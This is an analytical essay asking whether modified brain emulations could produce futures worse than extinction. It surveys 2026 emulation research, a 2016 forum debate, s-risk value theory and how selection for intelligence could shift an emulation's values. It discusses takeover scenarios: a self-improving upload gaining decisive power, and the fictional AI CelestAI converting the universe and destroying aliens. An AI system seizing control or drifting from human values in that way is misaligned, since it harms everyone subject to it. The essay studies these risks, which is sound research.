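# Would modified brain emulations produce outcomes worse than extinction?

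## Brain emulations and the argument about changing them

A brain emulation, also called an upload or an em, is a computer program that reproduces the workings of a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being, and nobody is close. People who think about the long-run future care about the idea because an emulation would be a mind with a human starting point that people could copy, speed up, save and edit like other software.

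Most of the problems with brain emulations come from modifying them. A modified emulation is a simulated brain that someone has altered after the scan, either by design or by trying many changes and keeping the ones that work. It might be far smarter than any human, and it might also want different things. Some writers expect such minds to produce a somewhat worse version of a good future, while others think the result could be worse than human extinction.

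### From a brain to a program

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, describes the procedure as scanning a brain, decoding the neural circuits in the scan, and running a model that corresponds one to one with the functions of the original, with a real or virtual body attached. With current methods, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image each section under an electron microscope. They then trace every neuron from slice to slice, using software and a lot of human correction, to produce a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. Emulation also requires a model of how each neuron turns the signals it receives into the signals it sends, and a computer that runs all of the neurons together and supplies them with sensory input.

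*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by running the same internal causal processes at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

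People expect a faithful emulation to begin with its original's values because whatever makes a woman love her children, or hold a grudge against her brother, is presumably somewhere in the structure and chemistry of her brain. If the program reproduces those causes, it reproduces both the love and the grudge, and nobody has to specify what humans care about. An AI built from scratch doesn't start with a person's values in this way.

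The expectation depends on how accurate the copy is, though, and it's hard to know in advance which details a copy can leave out. *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* describes details that are easy to miss. If an animal eats something new and feels sick a few hours later, it learns to avoid that food, apparently because the new taste sets off molecular changes in the cortex that last for up to eight hours. A researcher who assumed that neurons respond only to the last few seconds of input would miss this. An emulation could probably get by without food aversions. But mood, attachment and ambition may well depend on similar slow chemistry. If so, an emulation without it would differ from its original in the traits that matter here, even before anyone chose to modify it.

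If the copy of a brain is good, the result is a file. Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, starts from the fact that such a file can be copied at little expense, and that the copies diverge as each has its own experiences. *Everything and More*, a philosophy paper on the prospects of emulation, describes storing the model and moving it to new hardware, which is the source of the hope of immortality. An emulation's speed depends mostly on computing power, so a machine that can run one emulation at ten times human speed can instead run roughly ten at human speed. An experimenter can also save an emulation before a risky change and restore it if the change goes badly. Nothing in the technology would prevent her from making a thousand copies, altering each one slightly, testing them all, keeping the best and deleting the rest, though the ethics of doing so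 are dreadful.

How far people could deliberately edit an emulation depends on whether they understand what they have copied. *8 examples* contrasts two kinds of upload. In the first, the program is an opaque list of neurons and connections that runs a particular smart, nice person. Random changes mostly break it, so it would be fairly safe to own. In the second, researchers have worked out the brain's learning algorithms and drives, and the code is legible. Somebody could then give the cortex ten times as many neurons, or replace the innate drives with a drive to maximize a share price. The essayist would like the first kind to be feasible but doesn't believe it is. In a passage the essay quotes from *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful about copying without understanding. He argues that because evolution built brains to process signals robustly, the physical variables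 that carry the signals should be fairly well isolated from everything else in the cell, and we should be able to read them off.

The first emulations might be hard to improve except by trial and error if Hanson is right, but if he's wrong, anyone who can make an emulation will also know a good deal about how to change one.

### What exists in 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. No one has yet recorded the activity of individual neurons across that much of the brain in any species. Researchers have come closest with the larval zebrafish, at about 80% coverage, and the roundworm *C. elegans*, in which they have recorded about half of the 302 neurons. These recordings usually last minutes or hours, often with the animal's head clamped in place. Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole mammalian brains to remain extremely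 hard to record this way for the foreseeable future, because of physical limits on recording from living tissue.

Maps of the brain's wiring are further along, since they can be made slowly from dead tissue. About ten complete worm connectomes exist, plus several for the fruit fly. In mice, the largest dense reconstruction is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest in humans is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and proofreaders have finished 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, reconstructing the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would still cost more than eight trillion dollars.

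The newest results are mostly about flies. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announced a complete male connectome, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It also announced a preliminary dataset that combines neural activity and structure from a single larval zebrafish. The zebrafish data may be more useful for emulation, because such paired data is very rare and modellers need it to work out how structure produces activity. Another fly map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the nervous system interacts with the rest of the body. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*, the map is evidence against the idea that control of behaviour is centralized, which slightly weakens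 the case for emulating a brain without its body.

Companies' announcements have been much more dramatic. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross calling it the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, with a human brain as the long-term goal.

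Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest and quite explicit. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron is a simple unit that adds up its inputs, leaks some charge, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the network. Every 15 milliseconds, the program reads a few descending neurons, the cells that carry commands from brain to body. A real fly has over a thousand of them. The readings steer separate controllers that had already learned to imitate fly movements. The engineers chose by hand how strongly a given neuron should affect, for example, turning speed. The visual system also runs, but it influences behaviour so little that the company calls its activity somewhat "decorative".

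Eon Systems also says the emulation largely lacks internal state, plasticity, learning and hormonal change. A real fly reacts differently to sugar depending on whether it's hungry, aroused or about to lay eggs, but the emulated fly doesn't. These omissions are especially damaging for an argument about values, because they cover most of what we could reasonably describe as the fly wanting something.

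Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, makes the same point about a wave of September demonstrations in which hobbyists had fly connectomes playing video games: "we have not uploaded flies". A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong they are or how long the signal takes. The 2024 brain model that Eon built on gave every neuron identical parameters and scaled every connection by a single constant, which its makers found by trial and error. It still works surprisingly well, correctly predicting which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. This is evidence that wiring alone carries a lot of information about simple behaviour in an insect whose wiring varies little between individuals. Mineault notes that learning matters much more in mammalian cortex.

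Nothing comparable exists for humans. Research teams have run simulations of roughly human-brain size on large computer clusters, but these are feasibility tests that use simplified neurons and don't copy any particular person's brain. Everything below about the values of emulated people is therefore reasoning about a machine that doesn't exist, based partly on what we know about ordinary people.

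### The objection from partial emulations

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay from 2026, bases its objection on the long course of research needed to produce a human emulation. It accepts most of what enthusiasts say about the emulation itself. A true emulation would be a human being, so it would be an aligned or mostly aligned general intelligence, meaning one whose goals are compatible with ours. It could think fast, improve itself, and perhaps protect everyone else from more dangerous AI. The author admits that the emulation might damage its values while improving itself, or be corrupted by power, but thinks the risk would probably be worth taking.

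The trouble comes earlier, because researchers will go through years of partial emulations before they can emulate a complete person, such as an accurate model of one cell type, a working piece of cortex, or a learning rule without the drives that normally direct it. The project isn't near its goal until these are powerful enough to be useful, and AI developers will then build on them well before anyone finishes emulating a person. On this view, the research does harm for nearly its whole length and does good only at the very end, which most projects never reach.

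I find the part about filling gaps with machine learning the most relevant to modified emulations.

Where scientists can't measure what a brain mechanism does, they will be tempted to train a substitute until the whole emulation performs well. But it's much easier to find a substitute that works than one that matches the human mechanism. The essay describes a hypothetical near-emulation that behaves just like a person for thirty seconds, then slowly diverges as its inhuman learning algorithms take effect. Imperfect copying alone, without enhancement or competition, would then have caused value drift (a change in what a mind wants for its own sake, which the earlier mind wouldn't endorse).

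A critic in the comments agreed with the essay about projects that aim at full human emulation, but defended connectomics. He argued that the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which small laboratories will work out whether or not anyone maps a whole brain. In his view, human drives such as loneliness and compassion come from a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain, and researchers characterize only about ten of these a year. He said a whole-brain map would speed up that work and help people who want to build an AI with a decent disposition. The essay's author replied that his case wasn't mainly about connectomics-only projects, and that the record of people accepting a little acceleration of AI in exchange for safety is bad enough to justify strong suspicion by default. They seem to differ mostly on how much delay is worth giving up for progress on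 alignment. Neither disputes that a faithful emulation would start out with roughly human values, so the objection concerns whether to do the research and doesn't settle what a modified emulation would do.

### How the dispute began

The worry about the finished technology is older. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One category of outcome is the "shriek", where some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable.

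One of Bostrom's shrieks starts with a single upload that makes itself smarter, which makes it better at making itself smarter. If this happens suddenly enough, the upload reaches superhuman intelligence while everyone else is still at roughly the human level. It can then invent what it likes and stop anyone else from reaching its level. The world ends up reflecting the preferences of one egoistic mind. Bostrom remarks briefly that in the worst case this would be "worse than worthless", but he doesn't claim that the worst case is likely. The scenario doesn't require the upload's values to change, because a selfish person with unlimited power is enough to produce it.

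Changed values were the central issue in a 2016 exchange on an internet forum about AI risk. The opening essay proposed that emulations could start an intelligence explosion by running an evolutionary algorithm on themselves, repeatedly varying the copies and selecting the smarter ones. Since nobody understands brains well, selecting for intelligence would probably shift values too. But the author thought emulations might lose only some of the human values they started with. With AI built from scratch, he expected an outcome near one of two extremes. Either the designers get the goals right and the future is about as good as it can be, or they get them wrong and everyone dies. With emulations, he expected many more outcomes in between, clearly worse than the best achievable but clearly better than extinction. He also thought emulations were slightly more likely to lead to outcomes worse than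 extinction, because human brains already have a capacity for malice. On balance, he thought emulations were probably the safer route.

One commenter rejected nearly all of this. He thought modified uploads were *much* more likely to lead to something worse than extinction, and he couldn't see what the intermediate outcomes would be unless the author believed that a slight change in goals would change outcomes only slightly. His best example of a flawed future that was still better than death came from a piece of fiction in which an AI turns everyone into virtual ponies under its control and otherwise gives them what they value. That result depended on a programmer having given the AI the goal of satisfying human values. The commenter thought blind selection on brains would essentially never produce it and was far more likely to produce a mind that still wanted people around but had lost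 its compassion.

The author answered that it depends on the kind of change, because removing one of the things a mind values is much more dangerous than changing how much each of them counts. Someone else in the discussion was less worried than either of them. He argued that even if an uploaded person killed everyone else, one human would survive and would create company, since most people don't like being alone. Another participant pointed out that this works only if the survivor hasn't modified himself past any meaningful definition of "human".

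The meanings of "slightly" and "much" matter a lot in this exchange, and so does what the commenter is comparing with what. In an invented example, the best achievable future is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. Choosing emulations over AI from scratch moves 30 percentage points of probability from extinction to an intermediate outcome worth 0.5, a gain of 0.15. It also moves one percentage point from extinction to an outcome worth −20, a loss of 0.2. The emulation route is then the worse bet, even though the terrible outcome remains very unlikely. If the terrible outcome is worth only −1, the loss is 0.01 and hardly matters. So the author could be right about every probability and still be wrong about which route is safer.

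### The pessimist's argument in three premises

Neither side wrote the pessimistic case out in full. Put together from the exchange, with competition between emulations added as a second source of change, it goes like this:

1. Making emulations smarter, or leaving them to compete and multiply, changes what they want.
2. Once a mind is powerful enough, a small change in what it wants makes a large difference to the outcome.
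3. Some of those differences put the outcome below extinction, and not merely short of the best.

If all three hold, modified emulations could produce a future worse than extinction. The commenter's claim of "much more likely" is stronger. It also requires that a good share of the changes that would actually happen lead to outcomes worse than extinction. That is a claim about how brains respond to selection, and nobody has been able to test it.

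The first premise covers two mechanisms, and either can operate without the other. A careful project with one emulation and no rivals might avoid competition and still damage the emulation's values while trying to raise its intelligence. In a world full of unedited emulations, the personalities that copy themselves most would come to make up most of the population.

The second premise is the one the two main participants argued about directly. It concerns optimization power, which is how far an agent can push the world towards what it wants. A man who cares a little too much about status is a nuisance at work. If the same man controlled everything, his desire for status might shape billions of lives, or he might satisfy it so easily that it made no difference to anyone else. The premise holds only if the first outcome is the usual one.

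People tend to run the third premise together with the second, which makes the argument look stronger than it is. Losing almost everything of value is a large difference, but it need not be worse than extinction. A powerful mind that stopped caring about people altogether would most likely leave a future with no minds whose lives matter morally, which is about as bad as extinction. For the outcome to be worse, the changed mind has to keep other minds in existence and treat them so badly that the future is worse than an empty one. An emulation seems more likely than a random AI to keep other minds around because it begins as a person, which is also why the optimists like it, and people want company.

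## What "worse than extinction" means

Under the third premise, some futures are worse than extinction, so extinction needs a value to compare them with. That value is usually zero. A future's value is taken to be the sum of how good or bad each future life is for whoever lives it, and extinction leaves no lives to add up. A future is worse than extinction if its total is negative.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the simplest version of this sum. A mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy one as −1, and never existing as 0, so a future is negative if the unhappy outnumber the happy. This method ignores how intense the happiness or suffering is. Suppose six billion people are mildly content and four billion are in agony that is five times as bad as the contentment is good. Counting people gives +2 billion, but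 weighting by intensity gives −14 billion. Intensity matters a lot for emulations because someone who can edit a mind may be able to make it feel much more intensely than any human has.

Extinction can have a value of zero and still be important. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calculates that at least 10¹⁶ more people could live if a billion at a time inhabited the Earth for another billion years. If most future minds run on computers, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. If those lives would be good, extinction loses all of that value, though it doesn't add anything bad.

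Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated being bedridden, incontinent or dependent on a feeding tube as worse than death. They concede that the patients had not necessarily experienced the conditions they were judging. Also, a woman might reasonably prefer death to one more year in pain and still have had a good life. For a mind that doesn't exist yet, the relevant comparison is with never existing, so its life would have to be bad as a whole to count as worse.

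The zero point also assumes that the universe would stay empty after humans die out. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* points out that it may not. If aliens would have flourished without us, a future in which our descendants destroy them could be worse than our extinction, even if everyone left is happy.

### Four outcomes

If the best achievable future is worth 100, an empty future is worth about 0, and a negative one is worth less than that. An intermediate outcome is clearly above 0 and clearly below 100, so futures worth 5 and 90 both count as intermediate.

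Discussions of catastrophe tend to treat these as the same. One of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk is "flawed realization", in which civilization gets nearly all the technology it could ever have but permanently achieves only a small part of the value it could have. Futures worth 2, 0 and −300 all fit this description, but a future worth 40 probably doesn't. So a proof that modified emulations lead to existential catastrophe wouldn't show that they lead to anything worse than extinction.

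Some futures are hard to classify because their appearance is misleading. Bostrom describes a rich and capable civilization of machines that have replaced biological minds but aren't conscious. It would look like a triumph, but arguably nobody would be there to enjoy it, which makes it an empty future. If emulations are not conscious, every future populated only by emulations is also empty, whether it looks like paradise or torture. Doubts about machine consciousness therefore weaken the optimist's case for intermediate outcomes as much as the pessimist's case for negative ones.

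Two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it's worse than extinction. Imagine a trillion emulated clerks who process invoices all day. They feel no pain and not much pleasure, and they'd rather continue than stop. Competition among emulations might produce something like this. If each life is worth a hundredth of a good human life, the total equals ten billion good lives, more than the number of people alive today. If each is worth *minus* a hundredth, the total is minus ten billion. Nobody can judge a dull life precisely enough to tell which is right. The clerks' wish to continue doesn't settle whether their lives are good or bad overall, since their employers may have selected them for having that wish.

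A third case is the lone survivor from the 2016 exchange, an upload who kills everyone else and then creates companions. His own life is practically zero on a scale of 10⁵², so the value of the outcome depends on how he treats them. If he makes a billion copies of himself and they get along, the outcome is intermediate, though monotonous. If he makes himself king and the copies are servants who hate their work, it's probably negative. The copies soon diverge, so it seems reasonable to count them as separate people, each as capable of misery as he is.

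The clearest negative case is a world where someone keeps people alive in order to hurt them. *S-risks* (2017), a talk by the Foundational Research Institute, a group that works on preventing future suffering, gives a small-scale example from the television series *Black Mirror*. An upload called Greta refuses to run her owner's smart home, so a technician speeds up her simulation until she spends months in solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He only wants her to obey and doesn't enjoy her suffering. Nothing would stop him from doing the same to a million copies of her, and on fast enough hardware they could suffer for longer in one afternoon than humans have existed.

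### "Friendship is Optimal"

The commenter's pony story is *Friendship is Optimal*, which a writer who calls himself Iceman published in 2012. According to a fan-written summary on TV Tropes, a game studio builds an AI called CelestAI to run a *My Little Pony* game and gives it the goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies. CelestAI invents uploading and persuades nearly everyone to move into the game as a pony. It needs their consent, but the consent needn't be informed, and it gets one man drunk before asking him. The uploads stop ageing, have perfect health and feel at worst minor physical pain, though they can still suffer mentally. Biological humanity dies out within a few decades.

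The commenter's preference for this future over death is easy to understand if we count only the uploads. They live very long lives and are mostly satisfied with them. They have lost their bodies and much of their say over what happens, which would put the future's value below the best achievable but well above zero.

But CelestAI also converts the rest of the universe into computers. It uploads one alien species because it happens to fit its programmed definition of "human", and destroys others that don't. If humanity had died out instead, the aliens CelestAI destroys would have lived. If enough of them would have had good lives, the ponies' future is worse than human extinction, even though hardly anyone in it is unhappy.

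Iceman has since said, in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), that the story is a poor guide to real AI: "Nothing we have actually looks like this story!" He argues that current systems don't pursue a fixed goal the way CelestAI does. That makes the story's outcome less likely, but it doesn't affect how good or bad it would be.

### How the verdict depends on the theory of value

In the sum so far, a unit of suffering exactly cancels a unit of happiness, as in classical total utilitarianism. Sotala and Gloor note that on this view 10²⁰ miserable lives are as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good, and that a total utilitarian might accept huge amounts of suffering to get even more happiness.

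Suffering-focused views give suffering extra weight. We can write the value of a future as H − kS, where H is total happiness, S is total suffering, and k is the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. The Foundational Research Institute asks us to imagine a universe that is three quarters happiness and one quarter suffering. If the two are equally intense, we can set H at 75 and S at 25. When k is 1, the universe has a value of 50. When k is 3, its value is zero, the same as extinction, and any higher k makes it worse than extinction.

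Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* also describes stronger views, on which no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in intense suffering. On these views, almost any large future is worse than extinction unless it contains practically no such suffering. Someone who holds one would agree that modified emulations could easily lead to outcomes worse than extinction. But she would probably say the same about AI built from scratch that worked as intended, so her agreement is very little evidence about emulations in particular. Bostrom's early work on existential risk leans the other way. In 2002 he said that one of his categories of extinction scenario assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. He wrote that if the mythical Silenus was right that it's better not to exist, humanity's choosing to die out shouldn't count as a disaster.

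Other people think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create new happy people. On a strict reading, people who don't exist yet don't count, so creating a trillion emulations in agony wouldn't make a future any worse. Hardly anyone can accept that, and many prefer the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is at best neutral. This favors pessimists about emulations, because the miserable minds in an intermediate outcome count against it while the happy ones don't count in its favor.

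On these views, it also matters a great deal whether an upload is the same person as the original. If it is, a future of happy uploads is good for people alive today. If it isn't, a destructive scan kills the person and creates a stranger, whose happiness adds no value.

The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, values something that doesn't fit into the sum. He thinks we owe loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes the pursuit of justice and knowledge, our artistic traditions, and the lives of our grandchildren. He cares about continuity with the past as well as how well people live. The trillion clerks might do badly by this standard even if their lives are worth living, because they have dropped most of the project. It's less clear when a continuing project would be worse than one that had ended. A humanity that survived only as a torturer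 and his victims seems worse than extinction, but we can't draw the line from loyalty to the project alone.

### Does replacement by emulations count as extinction?

If emulations replaced every biological human, *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but humanity as Bostrom defines it would not. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, because he sees no reason to think that the biological species is what we should value. He suggests that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

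Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also rejects defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. Her first reason is that the species will die out eventually whatever we do, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the definition would have to specify *premature* extinction. Replacement by emulations could well be premature extinction for the species, but whether it would be a catastrophe depends on who comes next and how they live.

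It's clearest to reserve "extinction" for the case where humans die out and leave no successors. Otherwise the pony story is both an extinction and better than extinction. Bostrom's broad definition, oddly, lets humanity reach technological maturity in a world where nothing is conscious, because he classes the unconscious machine civilization as a flawed realization. That future doesn't count as extinction, even though it has the same value.

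If emulations killed eight billion people to take their place, that would be the worst crime in history, even if the emulations went on to have excellent lives. Yet the killings would barely change a sum over 10⁵² lives, and many people will take that as a reason to distrust the sum.

### Risks of astronomical suffering

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome with so much severe suffering that it would dwarf all suffering on Earth so far. Bostrom's concept of existential risk concerns lost potential rather than the amount of suffering. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* treats s-risks as a kind of existential risk, on the grounds that they curtail humanity's potential. The Foundational Research Institute allows for exceptions, since someone might regard a universe that is three-quarters happy as humanity's full potential even though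 it would contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

The same example shows that an s-risk needn't be worse than extinction. A future can also be worse than extinction without involving astronomical suffering. If the last thousand people were tortured for a century and then died, the total would be negative, though the suffering would be small by historical standards.

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of suffering outcome. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of a very large population suffers terribly, adding up to more suffering than in all of Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, the unhappy outnumber the happy at some point, though things might improve later. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. In this report, "worse than extinction" means roughly the third kind. In a forum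 thread called *Question about terminology for lesser x risks and s risks*, one researcher reserves "s-risk" for astronomical suffering that makes the value of the future negative. Most writers use the term more broadly, so an argument that emulations create s-risks may fall well short of showing that they would produce outcomes worse than extinction.

### Likelier, or likely?

The commenter's claim that modified uploads are "much more likely" to lead to something worse than extinction is most naturally read as a comparison with AI built from scratch. The claim would be true, for example, if the chance were one in ten thousand with AI from scratch and one in a hundred with emulations, even though such an outcome would be unlikely in both cases.

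The absolute claim, that negative outcomes are likely, needs much more support. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which wants more work on preventing s-risks, says the worst ones seem much less likely than human extinction. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* gives one reason for optimism: future agents will probably value what we value, or things we're neutral about, and are very unlikely to value exactly what we find bad. It also argues that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, and a damaged human mind could be either.

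Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together, partly because measures that reduce one risk may increase another. Choosing emulations over AI from scratch could be a trade of this kind. Here is an invented example:

| Outcome | Value | AI from scratch | Modified emulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 100 | 30% | 20% |
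| Intermediate | 40 | 0% | 50% |
| Empty | 0 | 70% | 28% |
| Negative | −N | 0% | 2% |

AI built from scratch has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the negative future has a value of −N, emulations have an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.02 × N = 40 − 0.02N. Emulations are the worse choice only if N is more than 500, so the negative future would have to be over five times as bad as the best future is good.

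For a total utilitarian who thinks that the same resources can produce about as much misery as happiness, N is around 100. Emulations then score 38 and AI from scratch scores 30. AI from scratch is better only if N is above 500, and to accept that, he would have to believe that the worst experiences are far more intense than the best ones, or give suffering more than five times the weight of happiness. The probability matters just as much. If N stays at 100 and the extra risk replaces empty futures, AI from scratch is better only if emulations have more than a 10% chance of a negative outcome. If emulations keep their original risk but AI from scratch has a 1% chance of the same negative outcome, again in place of empty futures, the threshold for N doubles to 1,000.

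Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If a future worth 40 counts as avoiding one, the rule favours emulations by 70% to 30% however large N is. Ignoring the size of N is a serious weakness when the disagreement is about how bad the worst outcomes are. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry and sets aside the people alive today would value the happy futures at no more than zero. If those futures are worth exactly zero, emulations are the worse choice for any N above zero.

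The example depends even more on the intermediate outcomes. If N is zero, emulations still need those outcomes to be worth more than 20 on average to beat AI from scratch. The commenter doubted that such outcomes would occur. If he's right and their 50% probability should go to the empty futures, the expected value of emulations falls to 20, which is lower than that of AI from scratch even without torture.

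## How making an emulation smarter could change what it wants

Competition aside, the process that worried people in the 2016 exchange requires only one emulation and someone who wants it to think better. An experimenter, who may well be an emulation of the same person, makes a thousand copies and alters each at random. She might strengthen some connections, change how fast a type of cell adapts, or add neurons to a patch of cortex. She gives all the copies hard problems, keeps only the one that does best, and starts again from that one.

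This could happen quickly. Suppose each copy needs a month of its own experience to show what it can do. If the hardware runs emulations a hundred times faster than a biological brain, one round takes about seven hours and a hundred rounds take a month. By then she would have deleted 99,900 copies, each of them a person or something very like one.

Copying an emulation does no harm and doesn't require understanding how the brain works. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, notes that an upload can check repeatedly that a copy is identical to the original before running it. He is much less confident about deliberate changes. New or stronger capacities may combine in ways nobody can fully predict, and so may ordinary learning and growth.

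### Why values move when nobody selects on them

Some of the same brain systems affect both ability and motivation. Dopamine, for example, affects both how people learn from rewards and how hard they'll work to get them. A change that keeps an emulation working on a puzzle for nine hours instead of three might do so by making it care more about winning.

A test of ability also partly measures attitude. Suppose two copies are equally clever, but one spends part of the exam worrying about the 998 others who are about to be deleted, and the other doesn't think about them. The second will probably score higher, and the experimenter, who sees only the scores, will conclude that it's smarter.

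She also has to keep all of the winner's alterations. If one improves memory and another weakens its affection for its family, she gets both. A breeder can eventually separate a good variant from a bad one because sexual reproduction reshuffles genes. Copying doesn't reshuffle alterations, so she can't separate them unless somebody knows which one did what.

Breeders have a formula for the average side effect of selection. When they select on one trait, a second trait changes each generation by

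change = i × r × σ

The selection intensity, i, is how many standard deviations the chosen individual is above average on the first trait. The correlation between effects on the two traits is r, and σ is the spread of effects on the second trait. Breeders also have to allow for the part of a trait that offspring don't inherit, but copying a file preserves the whole trait.

The following numbers are invented, except for the selection intensity, i. The best of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve lies about 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so i is 3.24. One unit of compassion is the standard deviation among ordinary people. Suppose the alterations change compassion with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, and these changes correlate at −0.1 with the alterations' effects on ability. Compassion then changes by 3.24 × (−0.1) × 0.05, a fall of about 0.016 units a round, which is too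 small for anyone to notice. After 100 rounds the fall is about 1.6 units, which takes someone of average compassion down to about the 5th percentile.

Chance also causes drift. Most of the change in the winner's compassion is unrelated to its test score. These random changes partly cancel out, so the typical size of their total grows with the square root of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds, the total has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100, or 0.5 units. Chance matters more than the correlation for the first ten rounds or so. Later the correlation dominates because it shifts compassion in the same direction every round.

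Luck also affects every other unmonitored trait. If fifty independent traits each drift randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 units, we should expect two or three to end up more than a full unit from where they started. These could be minor traits, such as a taste for spicy food or a dislike of crowds, or important ones, such as honesty or patience with children.

The result depends heavily on the sign of r, which nobody knows. It could be positive, because random damage might make a mind both duller and less kind. Picking the sharpest copy would then also mean picking one of the least damaged. With r at +0.1, compassion would *rise* by 1.6 units over 100 rounds if the average alteration had no effect on it. If the average alteration lowered compassion by 0.02 units, the two effects would nearly cancel.

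Evolution gives us a reason to expect r to be negative for at least some changes. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an essay comparing ways to produce much smarter people, relies on what it calls Algernon's law. According to this law, if evolution could have made a change to the human brain and didn't, the change was at best neutral for reproductive fitness. So a simple change that would make people smarter but didn't evolve probably has a drawback. Sometimes the drawback is that the brain needs more calories, which wouldn't matter for an emulation. But the change might also make parents lose interest in their babies, which natural selection would strongly disfavor but an ability test wouldn't detect.

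The same essay rates the potential for value drift "much higher" for emulations than for the other routes it considers, such as gene editing or brain implants. Its author thinks the structures below the cortex, which strongly influence what people want, are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model accurately. He also worries about researchers filling gaps in the model with whatever works. He bases the rating on these arguments rather than on measurements, and the essay's summary table warns that its numbers are made up.

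### Can blind changes make a brain smarter at all?

All of this assumes that the procedure can find a smarter copy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, has argued that brains are very hard to upgrade because each part evolved to work with all the others as they are. Evolution tested human brains across billions of lives, but only under the conditions those lives contained. He expects brains to break outside those conditions, and each successful change makes the next one riskier because it takes the brain further from anything evolution tested.

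One of his examples is Williams syndrome, which results from the loss of a small stretch of chromosome 7. People with the syndrome often talk fluently and remember words well, but may never learn basic arithmetic. They are also extraordinarily sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that this is partly because the frontal lobes are close to normal size in a brain that is otherwise too small, so their signals prevail more often than they should. If he's right, enlarging one region of an emulation could change what it attends to and whom it trusts, along with how well it reasons.

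Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, also expects little from reorganizing minds. He thinks brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so nobody will be able to do much beyond a limited set of tweaks. He does allow for some improvement, since part of his economic forecast assumes that a thousand useful tweaks are available. In a conversation reported in the 2016 forum essay, Hanson didn't seem very confident that evolutionary algorithms would fail to make emulations much smarter, but he was more confident that such enhancements wouldn't transform their society.

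In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list reply to the critic Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to decades-old financial software that survives only as object code, which machines can run but people can barely read. Someone who owned dozens of such programs could still struggle to write a clean, general one. Smigrodzki answered that brains are modular and organize themselves from fairly few principles. As evidence, he said that engineers can already move a limb by using a few hundred electrodes to bypass the spinal cord and parts of the brain. He expected future technicians to isolate an emulation's important memories and attitudes, protect them, and remove the rest. Hanson replied that one result with limbs doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software.

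Smigrodzki's version would be very good news for anyone worried about values, because people could keep an emulation's attitudes fixed while editing everything else. But moving an arm doesn't seem to be evidence for that. Engineers can check the motor system's output, but nobody knows where in the brain to look for someone's loyalty to her friends, or whether it has a location.

The 2016 author replied to Hanson that brains survive extreme injuries. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to treat severe epilepsy, and many of the patients, especially children, go on to walk, talk and attend school. He also cited studies in which electrical stimulation improved performance on narrow tasks. But while a brain that still works after losing a hemisphere has spare capacity, that doesn't mean random changes will improve it.

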